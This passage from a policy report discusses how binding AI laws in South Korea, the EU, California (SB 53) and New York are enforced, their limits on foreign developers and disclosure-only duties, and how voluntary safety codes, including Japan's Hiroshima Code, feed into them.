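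Binding laws are harder to enforce against **foreign companies**. South Korea requires large foreign providers, such as those with more than a million daily users in the country, to appoint a local representative. The fine for refusing is only 30 million won, so the rule depends on companies wanting good relations with the Korean government, as some probably do. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to assess whether they comply before they launch there. The EU has more leverage because its fines depend on worldwide turnover, but a developer with no European business that puts its model weights online from another country may still ignore EU law.

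Enforcement also takes expert staff. A study by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Japan would face the same problem if it passed its bill without greatly expanding Japan AISI.

The most serious objection to the American laws is that they require disclosure without setting real limits. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not prescribe "any particular standards" for what developers disclose. It only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could set a very high threshold, describe it clearly and still comply with the law.

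Supporters can reply that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about it. These rules make broken promises easier to punish, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will pause" could face a penalty if it carries on, so it would be much safer from a lawsuit if it wrote "we may consider pausing" instead. The duty to explain changes may discourage a company from weakening its framework, but does not prevent the company from doing so.

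This objection applies less to the EU's approach, because providers have to reduce systemic risks and the AI Office can judge whether they have done enough. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky models would also have gone further than California's law. Neither the EU nor the original New York bill set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, leaving regulators or courts to decide case by case.

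### Voluntary codes inside binding laws

The binding laws take much of their content from voluntary practice. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance, among other things, all of which companies had already described in their own policies or promised in Seoul. Both American laws also require large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU relies on its code of practice to set out its legal duties in detail.

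This gives voluntary work a second way to have influence, since a practice that has little effect on its own may later become a legal requirement. Japan's influence through this route is hard to find. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act mentions the Hiroshima Code, and the code lacks the features that these laws share with company policies, especially capability thresholds. A developer could cite the Hiroshima Code as an international standard in its Californian framework, but could equally cite a technical standard or the EU's code.

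California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues. One of those decisions is how much to expect of a framework that follows "best practices". If regulators judge developers by what most of the industry does, companies that weaken their policies together, as several did with their commitments to pause, could also lower the legal standard they must meet.
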